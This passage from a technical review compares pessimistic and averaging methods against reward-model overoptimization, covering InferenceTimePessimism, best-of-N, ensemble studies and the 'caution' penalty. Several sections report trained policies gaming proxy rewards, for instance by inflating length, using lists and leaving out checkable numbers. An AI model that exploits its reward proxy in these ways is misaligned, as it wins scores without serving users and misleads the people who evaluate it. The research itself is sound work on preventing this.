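up to constant factors. Most of the reasoning fits in a few lines. Write Ĉ for the coverage coefficient of the policy that the algorithm produces, and split the regret into three parts, as in the earlier analysis of single answers.

- The reward model may underrate the target policy's answers. On average it does so by at most √(Cε²).
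- The algorithm may give up proxy reward to avoid the penalty. The chosen policy has the best penalized score, so it gives up at most γ(C − Ĉ)/2.
- The reward model may overrate the chosen policy's answers, on average by at most √(Ĉε²). This is never more than γĈ/2 + ε²/(2γ), because a geometric mean cannot exceed an arithmetic mean.

Adding the three parts cancels the terms with Ĉ and leaves the bound above, with factors of one half on the last two terms. This cancellation is why pessimism works. The penalty grows in proportion to Ĉ, while the possible overrating grows only with its square root, so the penalty always exceeds the possible overrating for a policy that strays far enough.

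The term γC is the price of pessimism. It grows with the target policy's reliance on rare answers, and it remains even if the reward model is perfect. The term ε²/γ is the price of too little pessimism. The two are equal, and their sum is smallest, when γ = ε/√C. With ε = 0.02, the terms are:

| γ | C | √(Cε²) | Price of pessimism, γC | Price of too little, ε²/γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 16 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
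| 0.02 | 16 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| 0.00125 | 16 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| 0.005 | 64 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| 0.0025 | 64 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

For C = 16, the best γ is 0.005 and each term is 0.08. Quadrupling γ raises the pessimism term, γC, to 0.32, and so does keeping γ at 0.005 but comparing the result with a policy whose C is 64. A developer who sets γ for fairly common behaviour will therefore be too pessimistic about rarer behaviour. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.005, γC alone reaches 1 at C = 200, where the bound, ignoring constants, guarantees nothing.

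These figures are upper bounds, so the actual regret may be lower. But at the best γ, the upper bound is a constant multiple of the lower bound, so no algorithm could improve on it by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Choosing that γ requires knowing ε and C, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that developers may know neither.

Best-of-N has a different weakness. Ignoring constants, logarithms and the reward range, Huang and colleagues bound its regret by

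C/N + √(Nε²)

Drawing more candidates makes it more likely that one of them is good, but it also increases the risk of picking an overrated one. With ε = 0.02, the second term is 0.2 at N = 100 and 2 at N = 10,000, which is more than the whole reward range. Even with the best N, the best-of-N ceiling shrinks more slowly than the InferenceTimePessimism ceiling as the reward model improves. Halving ε cuts the best-of-N ceiling by about 37% and the InferenceTimePessimism ceiling by half.

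Best-of-N comes close to the optimum when no answer's probability ratio is much higher than the average ratio C. The dialogue writer meets this condition because every dialogue is exactly 16 times more likely. Huang and colleagues suggest this is why the two methods often tied in their experiments on questions with checkable answers.

### Why overrating does more harm than underrating

The case for pessimism in offline reinforcement learning rests on an asymmetry. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove that whoever picks the option with the highest proxy score has a regret of at most

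min over options of [shortfall of the option + amount by which the proxy underrates it] + max over options of [amount by which the proxy overrates it]

An option's shortfall is how much less true value it has than the best option. Because the option with the highest score is chosen, overrating even one option matters, while underrating matters little as long as at least one good option is not underrated.

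Their example has 1,000 actions. The first succeeds 99% of the time and has 10,000 trials in the data. Each of the others succeeds 1% of the time and has one trial. At least one of those 999 trials almost certainly succeeded, giving that action a perfect record. Choosing the action with the highest average therefore almost always selects a nearly worthless one, despite the abundant evidence for the first action. Choosing the action with the highest lower confidence bound selects the first action instead.

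*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) extends the argument to sequences of decisions. Its algorithm works backwards from the last step and subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the estimated value of every action. If the penalty is large enough to cover the estimation error everywhere, the regret is at most twice the total uncertainty along the path the best policy would take. This bound does not depend on how much data there is about other actions. In the paper's simplest case, the uncertainty at each step is proportional to 1/√(n + 1), where n is the number of times the data contain the best action in that situation. With 99 examples, the uncertainty is a tenth of what it is with none.

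The algorithm can therefore do better than the people or policies that produced the data. If they usually chose badly but sometimes chose well, the data may cover the good choices well enough for the algorithm to find them. If they never made the best choice, the uncertainty along the best path stays high, and Jin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can eliminate this part of the regret. Pessimism keeps lucky results from making bad actions look best, but it doesn't supply the missing information about good actions.

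The result also shows how little the worst-case theory has to say against strong pessimism. Buckman and colleagues give a bound with an adjustable weight λ between 0 and 1:

shortfall of a good policy + (1 + λ) · its uncertainty + (1 − λ) · the highest uncertainty of any policy

Suppose a policy with no shortfall has an uncertainty of 0.1, and the most uncertain policy has an uncertainty of 0.8. The bound is 0.9 without pessimism (λ = 0), 0.55 at λ = 0.5 and 0.2 at λ = 1. Buckman and colleagues write that the best λ generally lies between the extremes, but this doesn't follow from their bound. Raising λ never makes the bound larger, because no policy is more uncertain than the most uncertain one.

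Pessimism did greatly reduce performance in one of their experiments, which trained neural networks on 500,000 recorded moves from each of four simplified Atari games. In Freeway, the pessimistic method barely improved on copying the recorded behaviour, while the method without pessimism was close to optimal when the recordings mixed good play with a moderate amount of random play. Random moves cover more of the game, so there was probably less overrating for pessimism to prevent. Each result averages only three runs, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

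The penalty in those games measured distance from the recorded behaviour, regardless of how much data supported each action. Buckman and colleagues show that a fixed penalty of this kind may keep a policy from the optimum even with unlimited data. A penalty based on uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate. InferenceTimePessimism has the same weakness if a developer keeps γ fixed while the reward model improves, because the term γC does not depend on ε.

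### No rule is best on every problem

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, dispute the idea that theory singles out pessimism. They study a bandit problem, in which one must choose among k options with only a fixed record of past trials to go on. They compare rules that score each option by

average observed reward − λ/√(number of trials)

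A positive λ gives a pessimistic rule, zero gives plain averaging, and a negative λ gives an optimistic rule, which favours options with few trials.

All three are equally good by the standard worst-case criterion. For any λ not too far from zero in either direction, the worst-case regret is within a factor of about √log(kn) of the lowest any rule can achieve, where n is the total number of trials. The worst case depends mainly on the least-tried option, and no scoring rule can make up for the missing trials.

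The rules behave very differently on particular problems. If past users tried some good options many times and ignored the bad ones, pessimism picks a good option and optimism picks an untested bad one. If they tried only the bad options, optimism finds a good one and pessimism stays with a bad one. Xiao and colleagues confirmed with simulated problems that both kinds of case exist. They also proved that any algorithm that does as well as possible on one problem has arbitrarily larger regret than necessary on another problem, so no algorithm is best on every problem.

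One argument for pessimism is that the conditions that favour optimism are rarer. An optimistic rule needs plenty of data about every option worse than some good one, whereas a pessimistic rule needs plenty of data about one good option. Suppose five of ten options, chosen at random, have unlimited data and the others have one trial each. The pessimistic rule then has the lower regret bound in at least 99.6% of cases. With two options, one of them well tested, the figure is at least 50%. But the calculation compares upper bounds on regret rather than regret itself, and in real data the well-tested options are not chosen at random.

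Buckman and colleagues add that good policies are rare in most real tasks, so an untested policy with a high estimate is probably a bad policy whose estimate is too high by chance. Like the shrinkage formula in the previous section, this argument relies on an assumption about the prior, which can be wrong. The assumption seems more plausible for policy training, which can produce text that the reference policy would almost never write, than for best-of-16, where every candidate is an ordinary sample from a capable model.

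Xiao and colleagues defend pessimism differently, by changing the criterion. They weight regret by how hard it is to estimate the value of the best option, and pessimism is optimal by that standard. Jin and colleagues' lower bound has a similar form, because it divides regret by the uncertainty along the best policy's path. Under both criteria, a large loss counts for little when the data contain little information about the best option, and for much more when they contain a lot. This is sensible if a developer believes that the data already contain good answers to most prompts. But a developer who hopes to find answers better than any in the data depends on the cases where these criteria discount large losses.

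### When the policy gathers its own data

Pessimism can preserve the bias toward familiar behaviour even when a system can collect new data, because those data mainly cover the actions the policy takes.

Suppose option A is known to succeed 60% of the time. Option B succeeds either 90% or 10% of the time, with equal chance, and nobody knows which. The choice repeats 100 times. A pessimistic rule scores B at 10% and chooses A every time, for 60 expected successes. Someone who knew B's true rate would expect 90 successes if it is 90% and 60 if it is 10%, or 75 on average. Never trying B therefore loses 15 expected successes compared with knowing its rate.

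Now suppose the system tries B for the first ten rounds and then keeps whichever option looks better. The trials lose nothing if B is good, but if B is bad they produce one success instead of six, a loss of 5. The expected loss is 2.5, plus less than 0.1 for the rare cases in which the worse option looks better after ten trials.

Plain averaging would also stay with A here, because B's average is only 0.5. The loss in this example therefore comes from ignoring the value of the information gained by trying B, which both rules do. If B had a 70% chance of being good, its average would be 0.66, and plain averaging would try it in the first round. The pessimistic rule would still score B at 0.1 and never try it.

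Collecting more data with a pessimistic policy makes the imbalance worse. In the earlier example, the training data contained 100 essays and 3 dialogues, and the uncertainty was 0.2 for an essay and 1.0 for a dialogue. Suppose the policy then produces 1,000 more essays and human judges compare them. The new data reduce the reward model's uncertainty about an essay to 0.06 but leave its uncertainty about a dialogue at 1.0, so the case for trying a dialogue becomes weaker.

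When feedback is available, overrated options tend to get tried, and their poor results then lower their scores. An underrated option may never be tried, so its score may never improve. Online reinforcement learning, where a system can experiment, therefore adds a bonus for uncertainty. Jin and colleagues point out that their penalty is this bonus with the sign reversed. For models that are linear in known features, the penalty has the same form as the uncertainty U in the previous section, so one calculation can serve both purposes.

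Researchers have applied the same reversal to learning from preferences. Huang, Zhan and colleagues discuss a pessimistic training objective that adds a reward for keeping the reference policy's answers likely. Xie and colleagues (2024) subtract that term, which encourages the policy to move probability to other answers, and collect new preferences during training. According to Huang, Zhan and colleagues, this optimistic version has a guarantee for general policies, while the pessimistic version has one only if the set of possible policies meets a mathematical condition, which language models do not satisfy.

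They also note that collecting fresh feedback during training reduces overoptimization, because each round of judgments corrects the reward model on the answers the policy has started to give. Optimism and pessimism can therefore both reduce overoptimization, at different stages. A developer could generate unusual answers for paid raters to judge, retrain the reward model on the results, and still use a pessimistic score when choosing answers for users. In the A/B example, the ten trials of B would then take up raters' time but cause no failures for users. However, Huang, Zhan and colleagues describe such feedback as costly and, in many settings, impractical to gather.

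## What have experiments with reward model ensembles found?

In most experiments, an ensemble of reward models leads to better answers than a single reward model. It is less clear that pessimism improves much on plain averaging. Pessimism has helped most when the proxies were noisy and the optimization was heavy. Under lighter optimization, it has more often lowered true reward.

### Heavy optimization against noisy proxies

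Coste and colleagues carried out the first systematic test of reward model ensembles. They used a policy with 1.4 billion parameters, and a gold reward model with 7 billion in place of human judges. The policy generated two answers to each of 46,000 prompts, the gold model picked the better one, and the researchers trained five proxy reward models on those choices. Most of the results are for proxies with 44 million parameters. The researchers ran the main experiments once with clean labels and once with 25% flipped, to match roughly how often human raters disagree.

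The experiments used best-of-N with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, and 3,000 training steps of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In best-of-N, the average, the minimum rule and the variance penalty all beat a single proxy, with final gold reward up to about 30% higher with clean labels and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. The average overoptimized only when the labels were noisy, while the minimum rule and the variance penalty did not overoptimize in either case.

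Overoptimization was harder to control with PPO. Without a KL penalty, even the pessimistic rules overoptimized, though less than a single proxy did. A small KL penalty (β = 0.01) stopped this without notably reducing the gold reward. A single proxy needed β = 0.2, which clearly reduced the final gold reward. With noisy labels, the average did best at β = 0.1.

The next table compares the average with the variance penalty (λ = 0.5) when the labels were noisy. Each figure is the percentage of comparisons in which the ensemble's answer got a higher gold score than a single proxy's answer.

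| Method | Proxy size | Average | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 7 million | 57.7 | 61.3 |
| Best-of-N | 44 million | 57.8 | 58.2 |
| Best-of-N | 1.3 billion | 72.3 | 73.8 |
| PPO | 7 million | 50.8 | 59.0 |
| PPO | 1.3 billion | 56.2 | 63.1 |

Pessimistic aggregation adds seven or eight points in PPO but little in best-of-N, where most of the gain over a single proxy comes from averaging. The PPO figures are less precise, with standard deviations of more than three points.

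Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the five proxies' scores differed during PPO. With noisy labels, the variance of the scores grew about 2.5 times when the policy trained on their average, but only by about 20% with a variance penalty of λ = 0.1. The penalty therefore kept the policy away from answers whose scores differed widely. Some of those answers may have been good, since the gold reward shows only that avoiding them helped on balance.

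The exact settings mattered little. Most reasonable values of λ gave similar results, and going from four models to five changed little.

### What pessimism costs when there is less harm to avoid

Coste and colleagues found little evidence of the loss they warn the minimum rule can cause. With clean labels, the average did not overoptimize in best-of-N, so there was little harm for pessimism to prevent, and all three rules gained up to about 30%. With noisy labels, the minimum rule beat single proxies 58.3% of the time and the average beat them 57.8% of the time, a difference well within the margin of error.

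The loss in true performance is easier to see in *Helping or Herding?* (2023), in which Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues trained reward models on human preferences for summarizing Reddit posts and for answering as a helpful assistant. The reward models had 220 million, 770 million or 3 billion parameters, and a larger model from the same family served as the gold reward model. Every ensemble had five members. In some, the members differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning on the preferences. In others, the researchers had pretrained each member separately, which made the members more diverse.

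The researchers added a small training term that pulls the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero, so that the reward models' arbitrary zero points would not distort the minimum and the median.

Their best-of-N experiments used at most 64 summaries or 32 assistant replies, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 3.2 or 2.5. The 12,500 draws in the earlier study correspond to 8.4, so this was much lighter optimization. With the 3-billion-parameter reward models, the mean gold rewards were:

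| Task | Members differ in | Single model | Average | Lower confidence bound, λ = 1 | Minimum rule | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | fine-tuning | 0.585 | 0.695 | 0.644 | 0.638 | 0.625 |
| Summaries | pretraining | 0.585 | 0.831 | 0.781 | 0.735 | 0.757 |
| Assistant | fine-tuning | 0.811 | 0.884 | 0.837 | 0.814 | 0.859 |
| Assistant | pretraining | 0.811 | 0.932 | 0.876 | 0.858 | 0.892 |

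In the third row, averaging gained 0.073 over a single model and the minimum rule gained 0.003. The minimum rule therefore lost nearly all the benefit of having an ensemble, but it would look harmless if compared only with a single model.

Across all three reward model sizes, the average beat the minimum rule in nine of twelve comparisons. The exceptions were all on summaries with the two smaller sizes, where Eisenstein and colleagues suspect variance is a bigger problem.

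The minimum rule trailed the average by more in the more diverse ensembles. Over the six combinations of task and model size, the mean gap was 0.057 when the members differed in pretraining and 0.025 when they differed only in fine-tuning. This fits the earlier formula for the expected minimum, in which more independent errors produce a larger discount. The results therefore do not show that the minimum rule is worse than the average specifically in correlated ensembles, nor in small ones, since the experiment did not vary ensemble size.

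Pessimism accounts for only part of the deficit. The median is not a pessimistic rule, but it trailed the average in all twelve comparisons. With five models, the median and the minimum each return one model's score, so they lose much of the noise reduction that averaging provides. The lower confidence bound is a better test of pessimism because it uses all five scores, although estimating a standard deviation from five scores also adds some noise. Its deficit was about 0.05 in every row of the table.

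Results from policy training were more mixed. Eisenstein and colleagues report PPO results for the average and the lower confidence bound at several values of β. On the assistant task, training on the average gave the higher gold reward in 32 of 38 comparisons at the same β. On summaries, the average did better in 14 of 30 comparisons and the lower confidence bound in 15. Lighter optimization may explain some of the difference, because a reward that rises more slowly moves the policy less under the same KL penalty.

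The biggest differences appeared on the assistant task with the smallest reward models and a weak KL penalty (β = 0.025). Using a single reward model led to a final gold reward of −0.35. Pessimism raised the gold reward from 0.04 to 0.24 for ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, but lowered it from 1.22 to 0.64 for ensembles whose members differed in pretraining. These individual comparisons may be noisy, but varying the pretraining raised the gold reward far more than pessimism did in the ensembles that varied only in fine-tuning.

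### Whether pessimism pays off later

Light optimization in best-of-N means few draws, and in policy training it means few steps. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, measured the effect of pessimism at two points in the same training run. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with PPO, using a reward model with five output heads on a shared base. Each head learned from a different fifth of the data and gave both a score and an estimate of its own uncertainty. The training reward was

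w · (score of the most confident head) + (1 − w) · (lowest score of any head)

Setting w = 1 removes the pessimism, and setting w = 0 gives the minimum rule. The first term is one head's score rather than the average of all five, so w = 1 is closer to a single reward model than to a plain ensemble.

Yan and colleagues used no gold reward model for their main results. They tested the trained policies on 16 public benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and similar skills. On the 15 benchmarks that report accuracy, the model averaged 62.8% before training. Averaging the published results after training gives:

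| Training steps | w = 0 (minimum rule) | w = 0.2 | w = 0.4 | w = 0.6 | w = 0.8 | w = 1 (no pessimism) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 63.1 | 63.1 | 63.4 | 63.6 | 63.2 | 62.8 |
| 800 | 64.0 | 64.0 | 64.1 | 63.9 | 63.7 | 63.0 |

At 200 steps, the minimum rule was half a point behind the best mixture. By 800 steps it had caught up, so pessimism seems to have slowed the improvement without limiting it. But these differences are a few tenths of a point and have no error bars, so the ranking of the mixtures could easily be due to chance. After 800 steps, the more pessimistic settings scored about one point higher than no pessimism, which is a more convincing difference.

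A separate comparison did include the average of the heads, which performed between the minimum and the maximum and tended to decline after 800 steps. This ranking is the opposite of the one in the best-of-N results above. The longer training may explain the reversal. The different measure may also explain it, since the benchmarks partly test whether training has damaged skills the model already had.

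Yan and colleagues argue that overrating does more damage than underrating because most prompts have several good answers. If a rule wrongly rejects one, the policy can still find another, whereas an overrated bad answer can pull the whole policy in the wrong direction. This is plausible for ordinary questions, but less so for a problem with one unusual solution, where rejecting that solution leaves nothing as good to find.

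They also tried replacing all the rewards with random numbers. A constant reward did the least damage, random rewards did the most, and the minimum of several random rewards fell in between. They attribute this to the minimum narrowing the range of the rewards, which weakens a misleading training signal. This is true, but averaging narrows the range more. For five independent rewards with a standard deviation of 1, the minimum has a standard deviation of about 0.67 and the average about 0.45. The experiment therefore supports combining several scores more than combining them pessimistically.

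### The chance of ending below the starting point

A developer who can do only one training run may care more about the risk of making the model worse than about the mean result. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, designed a method to lower that risk. It multiplies the KL penalty for each answer by the uncertainty of that answer's reward. If the new policy doubles an answer's probability, the logarithm of the ratio is 0.69, so the penalty is 0.14β when the reward's uncertainty is 0.2 and 0.69β when it is 1.0. Unlike the variance penalty, this method does not penalize an uncertain answer if its probability is the same as in the reference policy.

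For a simplified version of the method, the cautious policy is provably no more likely than an ordinary one to perform worse than the reference policy. The proof assumes that reward errors are independent, normally distributed and zero on average, with known variances. It sets no upper limit on how much improvement the cautious policy gives up.

In their experiment, the cautious method lost most of the gain in gold reward that ordinary PPO achieved. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue the openings of film reviews, using ten reward heads and a gold reward model built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They trained 40 policies with each method and adjusted β so that both methods moved equally far from the reference policy. The reference policy had a mean gold reward of 0.19. Ordinary PPO raised it by 0.15, to 0.34, and the cautious method raised it by 0.03, to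 0.22.

The cautious policies varied less (a variance of 0.012, compared with 0.06), but this probably did not make up for their smaller gain. If the results were normally distributed, about 39% of the cautious policies would end below 0.19, compared with about 27% of the ordinary ones, so the method would have raised the risk it was meant to lower.

A later version of the work, *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025), trained 80 GPT-2 policies with each method. Five percent of the cautious policies ended below the starting point, compared with 29% of the ordinary ones. The mean gold reward was 0.34 for the cautious policies and 0.31 for the ordinary ones, which is not a statistically significant difference. It is unclear why the earlier loss in true performance disappeared, since both versions used the same gold reward model and ten reward models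 built on the same base model. One difference is that the later version describes the training reward as the average of the ten scores, while the earlier one trained each policy on a single head.

The 2025 study also tested two newer language models, with 500 million and 7 billion parameters. The cautious method lowered the risk in all six tests without significantly changing the mean. The smallest drop was from 29% to 24%, and the largest was from 36% to 7%. But these tests are of limited use for judging overoptimization. Another language model gave each answer a range of scores. The training reward was a random number from that range and the "true" reward was its midpoint, so the proxy was right on average by design. A method can do well on such a test by resisting noise, even if it doesn't protect against types of answers that the proxy consistently overrates.

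### Errors that all the models share

Eisenstein and colleagues looked for such consistent errors in their trained policies. They found five kinds of behavior that grew far beyond anything in the preference data, and their ensembles prevented none of them. On the assistant task, the share of answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the data to about 50%. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. In a third task, which rewarded factual consistency with a news article, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which left fewer statements that could be wrong.

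This analysis used ensembles that averaged their scores, so it did not test the minimum rule directly. But Eisenstein and colleagues report that all the members scored these changes as improvements, and a rule that relies on disagreement can do little when the members agree. The members agreed even though they had been pretrained separately. Separate pretraining did make models disagree more overall. Two 3-billion-parameter models chose the same best-of-16 summary 40% of the time, compared with 57% when they shared their pretraining. But it did not make them score lists or length differently.

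Their explanation implies that disagreement is an imperfect measure of unfamiliarity. Ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well for close calls, but they can underestimate it far from the training data, where all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. A good answer that is moderately unusual could then get a large discount, while a very strange bad answer gets almost none.

According to Afrin and Shihab, Gleave and Irving (2022) found that disagreement within an ensemble of language reward models was only weakly related to the models' actual errors. They attributed this partly to all the members coming from one pretrained model. Making the members more diverse might help, even without pretraining each one separately. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles made with LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by adding a small number of new weights, resisted reward hacking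 better than ensembles that differed only in their output layers.

### Whether the results hold for larger models

Coste and colleagues asked others to repeat their experiments with other datasets and larger language models. As of 2026, nobody seems to have directly repeated them with much larger policies and proxies. The studies described here extend the work, one with human preference labels and another with an 8-billion-parameter policy, but they change too much else to count as replications.

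Ensembles still beat single reward models in these later experiments, although Eisenstein and colleagues are more doubtful that ensembles can eliminate overoptimization. It is less certain that pessimism beats averaging, and the evidence conflicts on how its advantage changes with reward model size. In the best-of-N experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues, the minimum rule trailed averaging by a mean of 0.003 with the smallest reward models, 0.046 with the middle size and 0.074 with the largest, probably because more accurate reward models left less harm to avoid. But in the PPO experiments of Coste and colleagues, the variance penalty's lead over averaging was almost as large with reward models of 1.3 billion parameters as with those of 7 million.

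Neither pattern can be assumed to hold for current systems, because larger proxies may make fewer mistakes and more capable policies may be better at finding those that remain. Some researchers are also moving away from ensembles of ordinary reward models. Hahami and colleagues, for instance, propose a reward model that predicts a distribution of possible rewards for each answer.

### What a gold reward model cannot show

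Coste and colleagues trained their proxies on labels from a gold model that was itself trained on human preferences. If the gold model inherited the human raters' preference for conventional text, the proxies learned it too, and the evaluation counted that preference as correct.

A gold model that underrates unusual responses could hide the loss that matters most here. Suppose a dialogue has a true reward of 1.8 and an essay 1.6, but the gold model scores the dialogue 0.3 too low because it is unusual. If pessimism switches the choice from the dialogue to the essay, the gold score rises by 0.1 while the true reward falls by 0.2, so a gross loss is counted as avoided harm. A larger gold model trained on data from the same raters would not fix this.

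Gold models can also miss harm that pessimism might have prevented. Eisenstein and colleagues checked their results with a second evaluator, a large language model that had not seen the preference data. Policy training showed more overoptimization under this evaluator than under the gold model. They conclude that an evaluator trained on the same preferences as the proxies can overestimate how well a policy is doing. Errors in the gold model can therefore make pessimism look better or worse than it is, and gold scores alone are not enough to determine which error is larger.

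None of the figures above separates the prompts where pessimism helped from those where it hurt, so the total loss in these experiments on the prompts it hurt is unknown.

Some answers published by Coste and colleagues show that a high score may guarantee little. They asked their final policies for the closest airport to Seattle and described the results of the pessimistic methods as strong. All four pessimistic policies named Seattle–Tacoma International Airport, but they gave its distance as 10.7, 23.7, 43 and about 70 miles.

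## What happens on tasks where the right answer can be checked?

When a math problem has a known solution, the true reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Evaluation therefore doesn't require a gold reward model, and a rater's preference for conventional text can't distort it. On such tasks, pessimism has mostly raised accuracy when the reward model was weak and has sometimes lowered it when the reward model was strong. But most of the correct answers in these tests look ordinary, so the tests are a poor measure of how many good but unfamiliar answers pessimism rejects.

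### Penalizing answers that look unusual

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) reverses curiosity, a technique that gives a reinforcement learning system a bonus for reaching situations it cannot predict. The paper's method, caution, penalizes unpredictability instead. Caution needs only one reward model, so the penalty does not depend on disagreement between models.

1. Let the language model answer some training questions, and record the features that the reward model computes for each answer in its tenth layer.
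2. Train a separate network, the predictor, to reproduce those features.
3. For a new answer, measure the squared distance between the predicted features and the actual ones. The distance should be small for typical answers and larger for unusual ones.
4. Subtract a multiple of this distance from the proxy reward, and return the candidate with the highest result.

The predictor is trained on the language model's own answers, not on the reward model's training data, so caution penalizes kinds of answers the language model rarely writes, even if the reward model was trained on many like them.

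Yu and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters wrote up to 512 answers to each question, and a small open reward model called OASST scored them. After putting the reward and the distance on a common scale, the researchers varied caution's share of the final score:

score = (1 − share) · proxy reward − share · distance

When distance has a share of 0, the method is ordinary best-of-N, and when it has a share of 1, the reward model has no effect on the choice. At 0.8, one standard deviation of extra distance cancels four standard deviations of extra reward.

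A repeat of the sweep used a predictor trained on the features of a network with random weights, a common setup for curiosity. In the table, peak accuracy is the highest at any N, and final accuracy is the accuracy at N = 512.

| Caution's share | Final, reward model features | Final, random features | Peak, reward model features | Peak, random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.2% | 71.2% | 78.9% | 78.9% |
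| 0.2 | 72.5% | 71.3% | 79.5% | 78.7% |
| 0.4 | 76.0% | 72.1% | 80.3% | 78.5% |
| 0.6 | 80.2% | 73.1% | 81.5% | 78.4% |
| 0.8 | 81.0% | 74.9% | 82.1% | 78.1% |
| 1.0 | 79.8% | 72.9% | 81.3% | 77.0% |

With reward model features, final accuracy was highest when familiarity had a share of 0.8. It was 1.2 points lower with familiarity alone (a share of 1.0) and 9.8 points lower with no caution. The 1.2-point figure is uncertain because the gap between the combination and familiarity alone was 0.8 points in another comparison in the same paper.

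Drawing too many answers accounts for most of the 9.8 points. A developer who knew the best N could have reached 78.9% without any pessimism, recovering 7.7 of them. Caution scores 2.1 points higher than this well-tuned baseline at N = 512, or 3.2 points higher if the developer tunes N for caution too.

With random features, which measure unfamiliarity less well, the penalty still helped at N = 512, but peak accuracy fell steadily as the share rose and ended 1.9 points below plain best-of-N. Overoptimization has done the least damage at the peak, so the penalty had less harm to prevent there and its mistakes were easier to see.

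A predictor that reproduces the reward model's features too well can also lower final accuracy. Predictors that copied the reward model's architecture had about half the error of simpler ones, but final accuracy was 78.4% to 80.2% with them, compared with 81.3% to 82.2% with the simpler ones. Yu and colleagues explain that a predictor can no longer flag unusual answers if it reproduces their features too.

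### When it is better to ignore the reward model

Yu and colleagues then used the predictor trained on GSM8K for two harder sets of questions. MATH-500 contains difficult math problems, and BIG-Bench Hard contains reasoning tasks that mostly lie outside math. Each cell gives peak accuracy, then final accuracy:

| Questions | Reward model alone | Reward model and caution | Familiarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|
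| GSM8K | 79.3% / 71.5% | 82.6% / 81.1% | 81.3% / 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% / 8.5% | 12.3% / 10.1% | 13.6% / 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% / 1.7% | 18.5% / 11.0% | 22.9% / 22.1% |

Familiarity alone did best on both harder sets. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the reward model's reliance on surface patterns, such as length and step-by-step layout, when problems are unfamiliar. On BIG-Bench Hard, the answer with the highest reward out of 512 was almost always wrong, so giving the reward any weight made results worse. The appendix gives the combination's weight as 0.2 in one passage and 0.8 in another. The GSM8K results fit 0.8, but if the true figure was 0.2, a larger weight might have closed much of the gap.

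With a single draw, all three rules return the same random answer, so random choice is unlikely to beat the reward model's peak accuracy of 17.3% on BIG-Bench Hard. The most familiar of 512 answers was correct 22.1% of the time, so typical-looking answers were correct more often than random ones, even on questions that the language model usually got wrong.

That is a reason to trust familiarity on these questions, but it has little to do with uncertainty about the reward. A rule that ignores the reward model cannot underestimate a reward. It relies on ordinary answers being right more often, so it would do worse wherever unusual answers are better.

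### Whether caution rejected correct answers

The accuracy figures show only the net effect. Per 1,000 GSM8K questions, the best share of caution produced 98 more correct answers than the reward model alone. It also left 190 questions wrong, some of which the reward model alone may have answered correctly. The gross loss could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 19 percentage points. The avoided harm is 9.8 points larger than the loss, which puts it between 9.8 and 28.8 points.

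Caution improved the ranking in every published example. In one, a woman owes $100 at 2% interest a month for three months. The reward model ranked an answer of $105, which treated the monthly rate as an annual one, above the correct answer of $106, and caution reversed that order. In another, caution moved a correct answer about rodents in a pet shop from 976th place out of 1,000 to first. Yu and colleagues also plot every answer to two of the questions, marking each as correct or incorrect, but they do not count how many correct answers caution demoted.

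The required format makes such losses harder to see. The prompt told the model to put its final number after a row of hash marks. According to Yu and colleagues, most answers to the easier problems contain the right number, but some ignore the format, and familiarity filters these out. An answer with the right number in the wrong place apparently counts as an error, so the results don't count demoting it as a loss, although someone who only wanted the number would have lost a good answer.

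The gain is real for a developer whose software needs the right format to read the number automatically, but part of it comes from following instructions rather than from better math. Most typical answers also share that format, which makes this the easiest case for a penalty on unfamiliarity.

The assumptions of the paper's theorem give the pessimistic rule a similar advantage. True reward depends only on familiar features, which the proxy scores correctly, while unfamiliar features affect only the proxy reward. If the two kinds of feature contribute equally to the variance of the proxy reward, best-of-N obtains only about 71% of the improvement that the best candidate offers over a random one, however many answers it draws. The pessimistic rule's expected loss stays below a limit that does not grow with N, so the rule outperforms best-of-N when N is large enough.

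Under this assumption, an unusual idea can never make an answer good. The rule can still pass over a good answer because of irrelevant unusual features, but the model excludes cases where the unusual feature is valuable, such as an uncommon method that shortens a proof.

### InferenceTimePessimism and best-of-N

Huang and colleagues tested their algorithm on a wider range of models. The algorithm limits how much more likely any answer can become than it is under the reference policy. They combined several reference policies, of 2 to 7 billion parameters, with four reward models, and used questions from GSM8K, MATH, and the college math and chemistry parts of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. For each question, they generated about 20,000 answers and repeatedly drew smaller samples from them.

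The paper's tables compare InferenceTimePessimism at its best γ with best-of-N at N = 8,192. The next table gives the Mistral-7B results as the percentage change in accuracy from the reference policy, so a rise from 40% to 50% would be +25%. Each cell lists InferenceTimePessimism first and best-of-N second.

| Questions | OASST (1.4B) | Gemma-RM (2B) | Llama-RM (3B) | ArmoRM (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
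| GSM8K | +4 / −12 | +25 / +22 | +57 / +58 | +53 / +64 |
| MMLU | +1 / −2 | +15 / +13 | +35 / +37 | +25 / +22 |
| MATH | +10 / −20 | +46 / +47 | +130 / +133 | +91 / +102 |

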